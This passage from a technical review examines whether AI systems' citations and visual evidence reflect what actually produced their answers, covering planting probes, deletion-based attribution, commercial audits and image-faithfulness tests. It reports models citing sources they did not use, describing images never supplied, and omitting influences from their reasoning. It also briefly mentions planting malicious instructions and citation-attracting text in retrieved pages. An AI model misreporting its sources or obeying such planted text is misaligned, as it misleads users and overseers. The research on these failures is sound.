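
Post-rationalization means attaching a citation to an answer that came from somewhere else. The user sees the same text whether the model took the answer from the cited document or from its training.

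Formally, Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. By that definition a faithful citation is always correct. It seems more useful to keep support and use apart, because a model can also misread a leaflet and then cite it:

| | The leaflet supports the statement | The leaflet doesn't support it |
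|---|---|---|
| The model used the leaflet | The citation is sound | The model misread the leaflet, and the citation shows where |
| The model didn't use it | The citation is a lucky match | The citation is worthless |

A user who opens leaflet 2 and finds the warning has what she needs, and it may not matter to her how the model came by it. It matters to whoever runs the system, because if the manufacturer revises the leaflet, a model that reads it will change its advice, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new leaflet. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex to check quickly, so readers depend more on the model having used them properly.

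Testing whether a model used a cited document is harder than testing whether the document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. The first condition is hard to test from the output alone, because the output doesn't show how the model arrived at the statement. If someone deletes document 1 and the model still answers "Berlin", it may never have used the document, or it may have used it the first time and relied on memory the second.

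### Citation recall and precision

Most evaluations therefore measure support. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define the two standard measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. It counts every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement:

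$$\text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

N is the number of citations, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement on their own. T_ps is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

Suppose the system answers the warfarin question in three sentences with four citations:

| Sentence | Cites | What the leaflets contain | Fully supported? |
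|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen and aspirin both raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin." | 1 and 2 | Leaflet 1 has the warning for ibuprofen, leaflet 2 for aspirin | Yes, by the two together |
| "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice." | 3 | The same advice | Yes |
| "Tell your dentist you take warfarin, and stop it two days before treatment." | 4 | Only the advice to tell the dentist | No |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%. For precision, leaflet 3 counts as full support, and leaflets 1 and 2 count as useful partial support. Leaflet 4 also gives partial support, but it doesn't count because half of the sentence citing it has no source. Precision is (1 + 2)/4, or 75%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.71.

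The rule for partial support can lower precision even when support improves. If the system adds a fifth leaflet that covers both ibuprofen and aspirin, the first sentence has better support, but leaflets 1 and 2 no longer count, so precision drops to 2/5, or 40%.

A response can also score high when its key claim has no citation, if the score is an average over only the citations present. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached several citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat or describe what the user had asked about, and none to the answer, "three months".

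People can judge whether cited pages support a statement by asking whether they would accept the sentence "According to these pages, …" with the statement filled in. For large samples, researchers usually have a model judge whether the document implies the statement. Neither method tests whether the cited document is true or whether the model that wrote the answer used it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

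To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had a model answer a question with citations, copied a few words of the answer into a document that the model had not cited for those words, and ran the model again. If the citation moves to the altered document, the model seems to be matching words rather than citing the source of its answer.

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer. The planted text was two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers planted it in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for documents that the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. These percentages cover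 only the reruns in which the model repeated its earlier statement, which made up 63 to 70% of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to end every sentence with a citation to exactly one of five passages. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

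What the original experiment lacked was a control. An altered passage may attract citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without planting:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{not planted})$$

The control rate is zero by construction for a retrieved passage that the model had ignored. Removing the four added words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks the most probable token, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for the claim. Khan and Bhuyan measured a control rate of 0.2% for passages from unrelated questions.

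The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with planting and in all 69 without it. The rate without planting was 100% because the experimenters had selected passages that the model already cited, so the 84% is not evidence of post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the claim in question gives 9 of 69 with planting and none without, an effect of 13 percentage points. The 55% in the original study does not have this problem, since Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the planted statement.

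### Do better search agents cite more faithfully?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model. All three had learned to search and answer by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. (R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search.) None of the rewards depended on the citations. The table gives the share of claims for which the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited:

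| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web text with longer answers, so a model's rate on one dataset is weak evidence of how it performs in general.

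The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller but still worthwhile improvement. The agents normally run their own searches over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and a format they had not trained on. They declined to answer 15 to 52% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. The results are good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically fix citations, but they don't show how these agents cite when they run their own searches.

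### Susceptible is not the same as unfaithful

The probe measures how easily planted text can change what a model cites. Ordinary passages rarely contain four consecutive words from an answer the model has yet to write, so the results don't show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. That applies to Khan and Bhuyan's summary of their Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, and to the figure of up to 57% given by Wallat and colleagues.

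The probe may overstate the true share of unused citations, because a model may answer from the article on Heath Ledger and cite it properly on the first run, then change its citation on the second because the added words misled it. The probe may also miss some unused citations, since a model that learned in training who played the Joker may cite the right article every time without using it.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of the moves may have happened because the model was following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for that position could have added to the effect.

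Susceptibility still matters in practice. Anyone who can edit a web page could use the same trick to attract citations.

### Removing sources to see what the answer needed

Removing passages tests whether the model used them more directly than planting words does. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. Its method is contributive. Like LIME, it fits a linear equation to the results of many runs, each with a different selection of sentences from the retrieved text, to explain the probability of one chosen statement in the answer. It counts all selections equally, whereas LIME counts those close to the full text more. The equation predicts the statement's log-odds because a probability must stay between 0 and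 1, which a straight line doesn't. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and needed 32 runs, whereas leave-one-out would need 99.

The researchers tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two sets of questions. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, textual similarity and leave-one-out. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi.

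The scores can be combined with a test of support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked it whether the answer followed from them. Llama distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones considerably better this way than when it had all the retrieved text. They also hid malicious instructions in the retrieved text, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

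Duplicate leaflets remain a problem. In the earlier example, the probability of "No" was 0.2 with neither passage, 0.8 with either and 0.9 with both. Adding one passage therefore raises the log-odds of "No" by 2.77, and adding the other raises them by a further 0.81. A linear equation fitted to all four cases, ignoring the LASSO penalty, gives each passage the average of these effects, 1.79. It correctly predicts the effect of removing both passages, but its estimate for removing just one of the two is more than double the actual effect.

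The model's knowledge from training causes a similar difficulty. If the model would warn against ibuprofen even without the leaflets, removing them changes little and every score is near zero. A developer can conclude that the answer didn't need the leaflets, but not that the model ignored them. To test whether the model used them, she could put a false statement in a leaflet and see whether the answer changes to match, as in the experiment that placed Newport County in Ankara.

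Later work has reduced the computation needed to test the effect of removing text. AttriBoT, which Fengyuan Liu, Kandpal and Raffel introduced in 2024, approximates leave-one-out by reusing earlier computation, testing large blocks of text before small ones, and using a smaller model in place of the large one.

### Training models to cite what they used

Removing cited text can also provide a training signal. In 2025, Chuang and colleagues proposed SelfCite, which rewards a model for a citation if the response becomes less likely without the cited sentences and stays likely when only those sentences remain. These conditions apply the two deletion tests for highlights, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to citations. The reward needs no human labels. However, SelfCite's main reported gain is in citation F1, which measures whether the cited text supports the answer, not whether the model used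 it.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called CRAFT. The model lists the documents it will rely on, then reasons from them and answers. Training rewards the right format, a correct answer and a list that matches the documents known to contain the evidence. A larger language model judges the response and adds a reward if the reasoning uses only the listed documents, those documents support its claims, and the answer follows from the reasoning.

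On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, CRAFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers from 36% to 53%, and the share of its responses that the judge called faithful from 58% to 84%. But the judge reads only the text, so "faithful" here means that the answer, reasoning and documents agree. A model that remembered the answer and then wrote an argument from the right documents would also pass.

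Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting probe in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That would probably make models harder to fool this way, but it wouldn't necessarily make them use the passages they cite, because a model could learn to ignore stray phrases and still answer from memory.

### Audits of working systems

Outsiders usually can't remove a page from a commercial assistant's input, so audits examine what a user could check: whether the link opens, whether it leads to the right page, and whether the page supports the claim. None of the audits described here tested whether the model used the page to write its answer.

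**Does the page exist?** Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of the links failed. They classed a failed address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page. By that measure, the systems invented 3 to 13% of their addresses. The rate was 4.8% for ordinary models with search and 10.7% for the two deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

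Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete and a real page it never saved would count as invented. The sample size is also unclear, because the abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems but the counts for each system add up to 23,269. In a separate test of 168,021 addresses from three newer models, 8.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

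Broken links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three newer models a tool for checking addresses, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%, although the tool couldn't classify 10 to 20% of addresses. But a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news extract. The researchers gave each tool extracts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose extracts that led to the original within the first three results of a Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging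 from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

This audit can detect a wrong source or an invented URL, but it doesn't test whether sources support an answer's claims, because the tools weren't making claims that a source could support. Few people use a search assistant to identify a quotation, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the 60% is not an error rate for everyday questions.

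In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang published an early audit of whether cited pages support the claims in AI search engines' answers. They put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later audits still distinguish between unsupported claims and citations that don't support their claims.

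In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant problems in 45% of answers, and significant problems with sources in 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

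Journalists can notice faults that an automatic test would miss. Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited report didn't contain it. It also presented a satirical column about Tesla drivers as fact. When asked about the Gulf of Mexico's new name, it listed nine pages from a Belgian broadcaster but referred to only three in its answer. One of the others was about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

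The comparison between assistants needs some caution because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC, and the EBU and BBC think the request may have prompted this. The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

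In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in their own research agent, so the results describe the models rather than any company's product. Software extracted each claim and its citation, fetched the cited page, and had a language model judge whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were judged relevant, but only 39 to 77% of claims were judged to be supported. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its cited pages were judged relevant, but the language model found support for only 48% of its claims.

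As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The quality and relevance of the links hardly changed. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different pages after reading too many.

The paper's scoring may exaggerate the problem. If a paragraph has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may not be for all of them. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts. The sample may also be smaller than reported. The paper reports 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% fit 30 questions per model and can't come from 130.

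A company that runs its own search component could go further than any of these audits. For a sample of cited answers, it could remove each cited passage in turn from the model's input and record how often the statement became less likely. It would need a second test, with altered passages, for facts the model can state without the passage, such as the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

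## Explaining answers that depend on images as well as text

In the warfarin example, the drug's name appears only in the photograph. If the model misreads the label, it can cite a leaflet correctly, use it faithfully and still give advice about the wrong medicine. Explaining an answer that depends on an image therefore also involves asking whether the model used the picture at all and, if so, which region affected which word of the answer.

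### From photograph to tokens

Most multimodal models join an image encoder to an ordinary language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, resizes a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small adapter network converts the vector to the same length as a word's embedding. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) describes the usual design, in which these vectors go in front of the words of the prompt and attention mixes the two.

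The language model then handles patches like any other tokens, so attribution methods for words also work on patches. The results are less precise than they look because the encoder is usually a Transformer too, and the vector for one corner of the label may carry information about the drug name in the middle. Analyzing the patches also can't recover small print that became unreadable when the system shrank the photograph.

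### One map for each word

A saliency map for an image classifier colours each part of the picture by how much it contributed to a single label, such as "cat". A 20-token answer from a language model has 20 maps, one for each token, and they can differ considerably. Suppose a model is given a photograph and writes "The label reads warfarin, so no." The map for "warfarin" should highlight the label in the photograph. By the time the model writes "no", it can get "warfarin" from its own text, so the map for "no" may be almost blank even though the answer depended on the photograph.

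Masking applies leave-one-out to regions of the picture. The researcher covers a region with grey or blurred pixels and records how far the log-probability of the chosen token falls. The result depends on the size of the region. Masking one patch may hide only half a letter and leave a word on a label readable. A grey rectangle over the whole label hides the word, but the rectangle itself may affect the model's output.

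Gradient and relevance methods work as they do for text, with one score for each pair of image patch and output token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, point out that earlier words can affect the map for a later word, a problem classifiers don't have. When a model describes a table setting, for example, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate because the related word "plate" came earlier in the sentence.

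Their method, TAM, starts with a raw map for each token. It multiplies the final vector of every patch by the weights that the model uses to score that token, and sets negative results to zero. It then averages the maps of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those more closely related to the current one, and subtracts this average from the raw map:

$$\bar{A}_i=\big[\,D\big(A_i-s\,E_i\big)\big]_+$$

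Here A_i is the raw map for token i, E_i is the weighted average, s is a scale factor that makes sE_i fit A_i as closely as possible, and D is a filter that removes isolated specks. In an image with two patches, the raw map for "fork" might be 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the weighted average might be 1 on the fork and 5 on the plate. The best-fitting s is then (4×1 + 3×5)/(1² + 5²) = 0.73. Subtracting sE_i from A_i leaves 3.27 on the fork and −0.65 on the plate, and the negative value becomes zero.

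Li and colleagues compared the maps with outlines people had drawn around objects. On captions for everyday photographs, using the small model Qwen2-VL-2B, TAM raised the overlap between the highlighted area and the object from 21% to 27%. For words such as "is" and "the", which refer to nothing visible, it raised the share of the picture left unhighlighted from 52% to 68%. Attention-based maps left up to 97% unhighlighted for such words, but only because they highlighted very little for any word.

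As Li and colleagues say, these scores measure plausibility. A model might recognise a blurry fork mainly because it lies beside a plate. A faithful map would then highlight the plate, but TAM would tend to subtract that highlight and score better as a result. Li and colleagues argue that deletion tests of faithfulness don't work here because the model writes different text when the image changes. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the original answer and scoring it again with the highlighted patches masked.

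### Matching words with patches in retrieval

Some search systems compare a query directly with pictures, including pictures of document pages. CLIP, OpenAI's model from 2021, represents a whole image as one vector and a whole caption as another. The similarity between the two is a single number, so explaining it requires masking or gradients. Other systems keep a vector for every patch and every word. ColPali, which Faysse, Sibille and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each page of a document as an image and scores it by finding the best patch for each query token:

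$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

where q_i is the vector for token i of the query and d_j the vector for patch j of the page. Suppose the best match for "warfarin" is a patch in the heading of a leaflet, with a similarity of 0.9, and the best match for "ibuprofen" is in a warning box, with 0.7. The page scores 1.6, and the system can show which patch contributed each part. In one of the ColPali paper's examples, the query token "hour" matched the word "hourly" on the page and also the time axis of a chart.

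A ColPali score, like a BM25 score, is made up of separate parts. But BM25 counts words that anyone can find on the page, while ColPali compares vectors in which the encoder has already mixed information from different patches, so the vector for a patch in the heading may reflect text elsewhere on the page. To check, a developer could cover the warning box, encode the page again and see whether the score for "ibuprofen" falls.

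### How much of the answer came from the text

MM-SHAP compares the contributions of the image and the text. It calculates a Shapley value φ for every text token and image patch, ignores the signs, and adds up each group:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\quad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|$$

If the absolute contributions total 0.6 for the text and 0.2 for the image, the text share is 0.6/0.8 = 75%. For answers of several tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank first average each input's signed contributions over the output tokens. If an image patch makes one word more likely and another less likely, its contributions can cancel out, and the patch will seem to have had no effect.

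One study measured how much the text contributed to the answers of four open models with 7 billion parameters, using 100 random examples from each dataset. On VQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, the text share ranged from 85% to 97%. It was no lower on a version of another dataset, GQA, that leaves less room for guessing from the wording.

A high text share doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the image. Suppose a model answering a yes-or-no question gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone, 0 from the image alone (because there is no question to answer) and 1 from both. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added gives the text 0.75 and the image 0.25. The text share is therefore 75%, even though the model can only guess without the image. A high image share doesn't show that the answer is right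 either, because a model may rely heavily on the photograph and still misread "warfarin" as "vitamin".

The study's accuracy tests also give evidence of shortcuts. BakLLaVA, one of the four models, was right 83% of the time when choosing between a correct caption and a subtly wrong one. But when it was shown a single caption and asked whether it matched the picture, it rejected every caption, correct or not. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that models can do well on the first test by picking the caption that sounds more likely.

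Parcalabescu and Frank also compared which inputs mattered for an answer with which mattered for the model's explanation of it. Their score, CC-SHAP, is 1 if the contributions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On the caption tests, three of the four models had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. All four relied more on the image when explaining than when answering, with the text share falling by 1 to 30 percentage points. Parcalabescu and Frank call this inconsistent because the models used the image to justify answers that had hardly depended on it. Part of the shift may be harmless, since an explanation has to name things in the image and an answer such as "Yes" does not. But a user who reads a detailed description of the image could easily overestimate how much it influenced the answer.

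### Taking the image away

A more direct test is to ask the question again without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. They didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy.

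That figure includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing among the five options scores 20%. Above that level, GPT-5.1 still kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%, without the images.

Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always larger than the accuracy gained by adding them, but their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro suggest otherwise on two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions, the model answered 38% correctly without images (758 of 2,000) and 78% with them, a gain of 40 points.

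The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, with three models, this removed 77% of the questions. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49%, so many of the deleted questions may be good ones. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the remaining questions, with the images, was 15.4%, which is below chance. By removing questions that were easy for the model, the deletion had left those it tended to get wrong.

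A text-only model provides stronger evidence that benchmark questions can be answered without the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many answers could be inferred from the wording and structure of the questions. It doesn't show that the larger models ignore X-rays when they have them, since a model may be able to reach the same answer from either the X-ray or the text, as with the duplicate leaflets.

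The importance of the image also depends heavily on the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models through their APIs in ten domains. On 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Including the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

Models also describe images that aren't there. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details without mentioning that the image was missing more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests that because training data never contains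 missing images, the model fills the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies the question, which tends to show something noteworthy because those are the images people mostly collect.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if it can see a picture, though they haven't examined its internal computation. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will therefore miss some of the questions it can answer without the image. If the warfarin user's image fails to upload, the system might read out a drug name from a label it never received.

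### Images that contradict expectations

A model that ignores the image and one that reads it correctly will often give the same answer, because most images show what people expect. In 2025, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues distinguished the two by editing images of familiar things, for example adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asking models to count. The leading models at the time averaged only 17% accuracy, typically giving the usual number instead of the one shown.

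The models had evidently used the picture to recognise the logo or the animal, and then answered from memory. A model can therefore use the image for one step of an answer but not the next. In the warfarin case, it might recognise the box by its colours and recall the usual dose without reading the dose printed on that particular box.

An image can also affect an answer without appearing in the model's reasoning. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) put pictures of simple symbols into prompts, measured whether each picture shifted the model's behaviour, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. When the pictures were inserted without comment, GPT-5.4 never mentioned them in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted pictures that had shifted its behaviour 35.5% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to look at the picture, the omission rate fell to 32.7% for GPT-5.4 and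 3.5% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 also made the opposite mistake, mostly claiming that a symbol had guided its strategy even when the symbol had no measurable effect.

This experiment has the same design as the hint experiment, but the hint is a picture. Its labels are rough because the researchers sorted the reasoning by matching text patterns and measured each picture's effect over many runs, so a picture that usually shifts the model's behaviour may have had no effect in a particular run.

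### Does zooming in affect the answer?

Some models can now inspect an image while they reason, a technique called thinking with images. The model requests a region of the image, and software crops and enlarges it, then adds the close-up to the prompt before the model continues. The user sees the close-ups, which look like a record of where the model found its evidence. As with a chain of thought, they explain the answer only if they affected it.

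Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested reasoning that combines text with crops of the image. They either planted mistakes in the text or replaced each crop with one from a different part of the picture. On V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs, planting mistakes lowered the accuracy of the model DeepEyes by 13.1 percentage points. Replacing the crops lowered it by 1.0 point, well within chance variation.

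The comparison favours the text, however, because the researchers kept the rest of the reasoning unchanged. If the model had already written "the mug is red" after seeing the right crop, it could still read that sentence once the crop was gone. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o try to answer the questions from DeepEyes's crops alone. It succeeded 59% of the time on V*, but only 26% of the time on much larger pictures.

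Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the problem by swapping the crops while the model was still working. Whatever region the model requested, it received a random one of the same shape. The table shows accuracy on V*:

| Model | No zooming | Normal zooming | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
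| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The crops made no difference to DeepEyes's accuracy. The contents of the crops clearly affected Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, but the size of their drop in accuracy is misleading. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 84% of the time with no crops, so losing the evidence can't explain a fall to 30%. The models often identified the crop as wrong in their reasoning and requested another, until they reached the limit on requests. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

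On V*, they also measured how much each crop changed the gap between the probability of the right option and that of the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, the gap grew by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one, so most of the gain in confidence came from zooming, whatever the crop contained. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.20 after a real crop and by almost nothing after a random one. But in 64% of cases, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop, so the model hardly needed the crop.

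Another test is whether the model describes a crop correctly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the first crop on V* with one that contained the object in question or one that didn't. DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the crops without it. CodeV, a model trained to zoom in on the right place, made the opposite error and reported the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. A user who checked only where CodeV had zoomed would have missed this error. The position and size of a crop are generally poor guides to a model's performance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that DeepEyes's crops fitted the evidence more tightly than those of the Qwen3-VL models, without making its answers more accurate.

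Training is a likely cause, because developers reward these models mainly for correct answers, and a model can often answer correctly without zooming. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% during training, and the rate at which it reported absent objects as present rose from 52% to 100%.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of such training on a model's use of zooming from its effect on the model's accuracy without zooming. They split the gain in accuracy with zooming into the gain without it and the change in the gap between the two accuracies. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% with zooming and from 62% to 74% without, 12 of the 15 points don't depend on zooming and only 3 do. Even those 3 points may mean that zooming has stopped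 doing harm. Across two models and six benchmarks, they found that most of the improvement didn't depend on zooming, and that training made the models better at avoiding errors caused by zooming than at using it to correct mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues chose training questions that their model, FaithTwI, answered better with the correct crop than with the whole picture alone, and they updated the selection as the model improved. In the same test, it missed the object in 8.7% of the crops that contained it and reported it in 2.2% of those that didn't. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model they started with. A correct description of a crop still doesn't prove that the crop determined the answer, but it makes the crop much more useful to someone checking the result.

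### Following an object through the network

Researchers with access to a multimodal model's weights can study where it stores information about an image. In 2024, Neo, Ong and colleagues did this with LLaVA by locating the image patches that covered an object, such as a dog, and replacing their vectors with an average that carried no information about the object. The model's accuracy at identifying objects fell by more than 70%, so it depended on those patches more than on information spread across the whole image.

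They then calculated which words the vectors at each layer would produce if they were the final activations. In the later layers, the vectors for image patches increasingly corresponded to words for what the patches showed, although nobody had trained the model to name individual patches. They also blocked attention between the object's patches and the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and found that information about the object's identity reaches that position in the middle to late layers. Text-only models recall facts in a similar way.

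For the warfarin system, a developer could run the same test on the patches that cover the drug's name. If replacing them left the answer unchanged, the model must have found the name elsewhere or answered without it. The objection to deletion applies here too, because the encoder would not normally produce an average vector.

Internal features can also respond to both words and pictures. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, yet one of its features responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge as well as written mentions of it. Such a feature could help a developer check what the model recognised. Detecting whether the model used the image to produce its answer is harder. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trains probes to detect answers that don't rely on the picture, and labels its examples by comparing the model's replies with and without the image.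 The paper describes these labels as only a stand-in, because matching replies don't prove that the model ignored the picture.

### Video and audio

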